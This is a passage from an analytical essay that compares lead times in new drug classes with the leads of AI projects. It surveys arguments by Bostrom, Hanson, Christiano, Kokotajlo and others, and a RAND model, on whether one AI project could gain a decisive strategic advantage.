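The size of the advantage depends far more on how widely the speed-up spreads than on whether today's lead is 40 days or 50. Drug companies' experience suggests that useful knowledge reaches rivals early. But no drug has made its owner's laboratory ten times faster, so the drug record can't show how much of such a speed-up would spread.

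### Could one project dominate?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that the first project to build an AI far more capable than people might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough technological and other superiority to achieve "complete world domination". This is a much stronger claim than that the project would lead a market.

Nick Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* compares the gap between AI projects with the length of the takeoff, the rise from roughly human-level AI to something vastly more capable. He called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes to days, moderate if it lasted months or years, and slow if it lasted decades or longer, and he thought a slow one less likely. He expected the gaps between projects to be like those between countries building nuclear weapons or rockets, which were years or decades. A project could then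 finish its takeoff before the next one began. The economist Robin Hanson summarised the argument in a review of the book on his blog, Overcoming Bias.

With the AI lags measured so far, only a very short takeoff would produce that result. If the takeoff lasts a week and the follower is 96 days behind, the leader finishes about three months before the follower starts. If it lasts two years, the follower starts when the leader is about 13% of the way through. But Bostrom also argues, according to a reader's summary of the relevant chapter, *Superintelligence* (2020), that exponential growth could put the leader decisively ahead "even if the takeoff is not fast". The middle column of the table above shows such a case, in which a follower never falls more than 47 days behind but still faces a fourteenfold disadvantage.

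The drug record gives some reason to doubt the comparison with nuclear weapons. Several companies could read the same research and expected to profit from it, and half of the 18 new drug classes of the late 1990s had a second drug within a year. But the typical lag is a poor guide to the risk of domination, because some leads last much longer. Two of the 18 classes had no rival for more than five years, over four times the median. A drug company with such a long lead makes more money than expected, and then its patent ends. If a lead that long could let one AI project dominate the rest, it would only have to happen once. The drug data don't show how long an AI takeoff would last.

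Hanson accepted that machines would eventually outperform people at almost everything, but not that one small project could outpace the rest of the world. He described intelligence as many separate abilities, each hard to improve. A project would have to improve thousands of them faster than everyone else combined, which he found implausible. He argued that if better software makes it easier to write more software, it should help people outside the project almost as much. A project could isolate itself to keep its discoveries, but it would then give up the revenue it needed to grow.

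In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says that most innovation consists of many small improvements, and that citations show no field of academic research advancing mainly through a few great papers. He also thought then that human-level AI was at least a century away. That looks much less plausible now, but his objection to a single dominant project doesn't depend on the date.

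Progress in drugs comes in bigger steps than Hanson expects in AI, since a molecule is either approved or not. Rivals still followed closely, which suggests that a big discovery need not produce a long lead. The research behind it is often public, and other companies may be near the same discovery. The records that Cockburn and Henderson collected from ten drug companies also support Hanson, because companies did slightly better when their competitors were more productive. But his case depends on research tools helping outsiders almost as much as insiders. The drug record doesn't test that, because drug companies sell medicines to patients rather than research tools to competitors.

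The AI researcher Paul Christiano took a position between Bostrom's and Hanson's in the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book. He agreed that a very fast change in capability could give one project a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised everyone else. Without such a change, he wrote, "I don't see much reason to think of AI as exceptional."

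In the same discussion, a participant quoted an estimate that a team with a budget of $1 billion would need about a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Christiano pointed out that even this would give it only a modest share of world output, and that after a 1,000-fold increase it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. A project that began with $100 billion would need only a hundredth of those increases to reach the same sizes. Even if capability translated directly into production, the factor of 14 would bring that project to $1.4 trillion, a little over 1% of world output.

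The participant who quoted the estimate thought it was too high, since a project could steal what others produced or control a small but crucial part of the world economy, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. Christiano thought it more likely that governments would seize a dominant company's assets by force. Another participant suggested that the United States had been close to a decisive advantage in 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs. A sceptic answered that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941–42. Technical superiority does not automatically give control, and drug markets offer no evidence on when it would, because the loser in those markets loses sales at worst.

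*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) gives a reason to expect gradual change. It's usually easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so someone will build the worse version first. A slightly worse version of a transformative AI would already transform the economy and the balance of military power. The better one would then enter a world that already had many systems nearly as good. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the essay as reviving some of Hanson's arguments and adding new ones.

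Tagamet's history fits the first half of this. Burimamide, an early and worse version, was enough to start Glaxo working on the same target. The second half fits less well, since neither burimamide nor its successor metiamide reached the market. Rivals can learn a great deal from a slightly worse drug that is worth nothing to patients. Much of the disagreement between Christiano and Bostrom is about whether AI has similar thresholds, below which a system is of little use for research and above which it is enormously useful.

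Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued from historical cases that a project could dominate even in a gradual takeoff, with AI working like an Industrial Revolution running 10 to 100 times faster. A few months later, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he withdrew one of his main arguments because he had not allowed for leads getting shorter in calendar time as progress speeds up generally. This is the difference between the last two columns of the table. The drug record supports his correction only loosely, because the gap between drugs fell by several years as rivals started closer together, while development remained slow.

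### Recent arguments about short leads

More recent writers have focused on whether AI could automate AI research. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, from the research organisation Forethought, considers what would happen if AI could do all of that research by the end of 2027. Forethought expects that better software would then drive most of the progress and that capability would rise quickly. This would increase the risk that one company or government gains a decisive advantage. Software can be improved without building a new chip factory, so a leader could gain a lot in a short time. A drug company still has to wait to see whether patients get better or worse, which is one reason drug leads offer so little guidance about AI.

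In "The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons. He also thinks every month of lead matters for safety, since developers in a close race have less time to be careful. The drug record offers no evidence on the military claim. On safety, Celebrex and Vioxx show how a close race can leave a follower with little to learn from the leader's experience. But Merck still had to complete its trials before it could sell Vioxx, however close Searle was, and AI developers in a close race may face no similar requirement.

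Sytsma's RAND report is the most detailed attempt to work out when a short lead grows. It models two economies, a leader and a follower, after AI has become able to do any job a person can. For between three months and two years, the leader has better technology, wider use of AI and more hardware. After that, the lead shrinks or grows depending on how fast the follower learns, how much the leader's AI improves its successor, and how much of its extra income the leader spends on hardware.

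Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different values for these effects. The table shows how often the economies converged and how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. The first number in each cell is for economies where investment responds quickly to higher productivity, and the second is for those where it responds slowly.

| Initial lead | Economies converge | Leader reaches 100 times the follower's income |
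|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% / 24% | 46% / 39% |
| 6 months | 20% / 22% | 53% / 45% |
| 12 months | 21% / 20% | 57% / 46% |
| 24 months | 22% / 20% | 62% / 58% |

The length of the initial lead had little effect on whether the economies converged, and mainly affected how far apart they ended up when they didn't. A lead of three months, about the median AI lag, was often enough to start a runaway. Even in a runaway, when better AI directly sped up further progress, the leader needed about ten years on average to reach a hundredfold advantage.

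Sytsma presents the results as conditional on the model's assumptions, and these percentages are not probabilities. One number in the model determines whether a technological lead tends to shrink or grow by itself, and Sytsma drew it evenly from a range of −0.30 to 0.50. Any value above zero makes the economies diverge. Such values make up 62.5% of the range and occurred in 96% of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, so most of the divergence came from the choice of range.

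The top of the range depends on further assumptions. Sytsma supposed that only the leader has automated its AI research, making its software progress four times as fast, and that a quarter of this speed-up lasts after rivals have copied and learned what they can. If rivals could copy the whole speed-up, this source of growth would disappear. No measurement supports the figure of a quarter.

Drugs are a useful comparison because rival drug companies learned a lot from each other even though patents protected every molecule. AI companies can also learn from their rivals' products, but they may not be able to get the computing power to act on what they learn. In Sytsma's model, a shortage of hardware can protect the leader if its extra income lets it build faster than the follower. The leader reached a hundredfold gap in 82 runs even though its technological lead tended to shrink by itself,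 and in 80 of those runs the gap was driven by this cycle of income and hardware.
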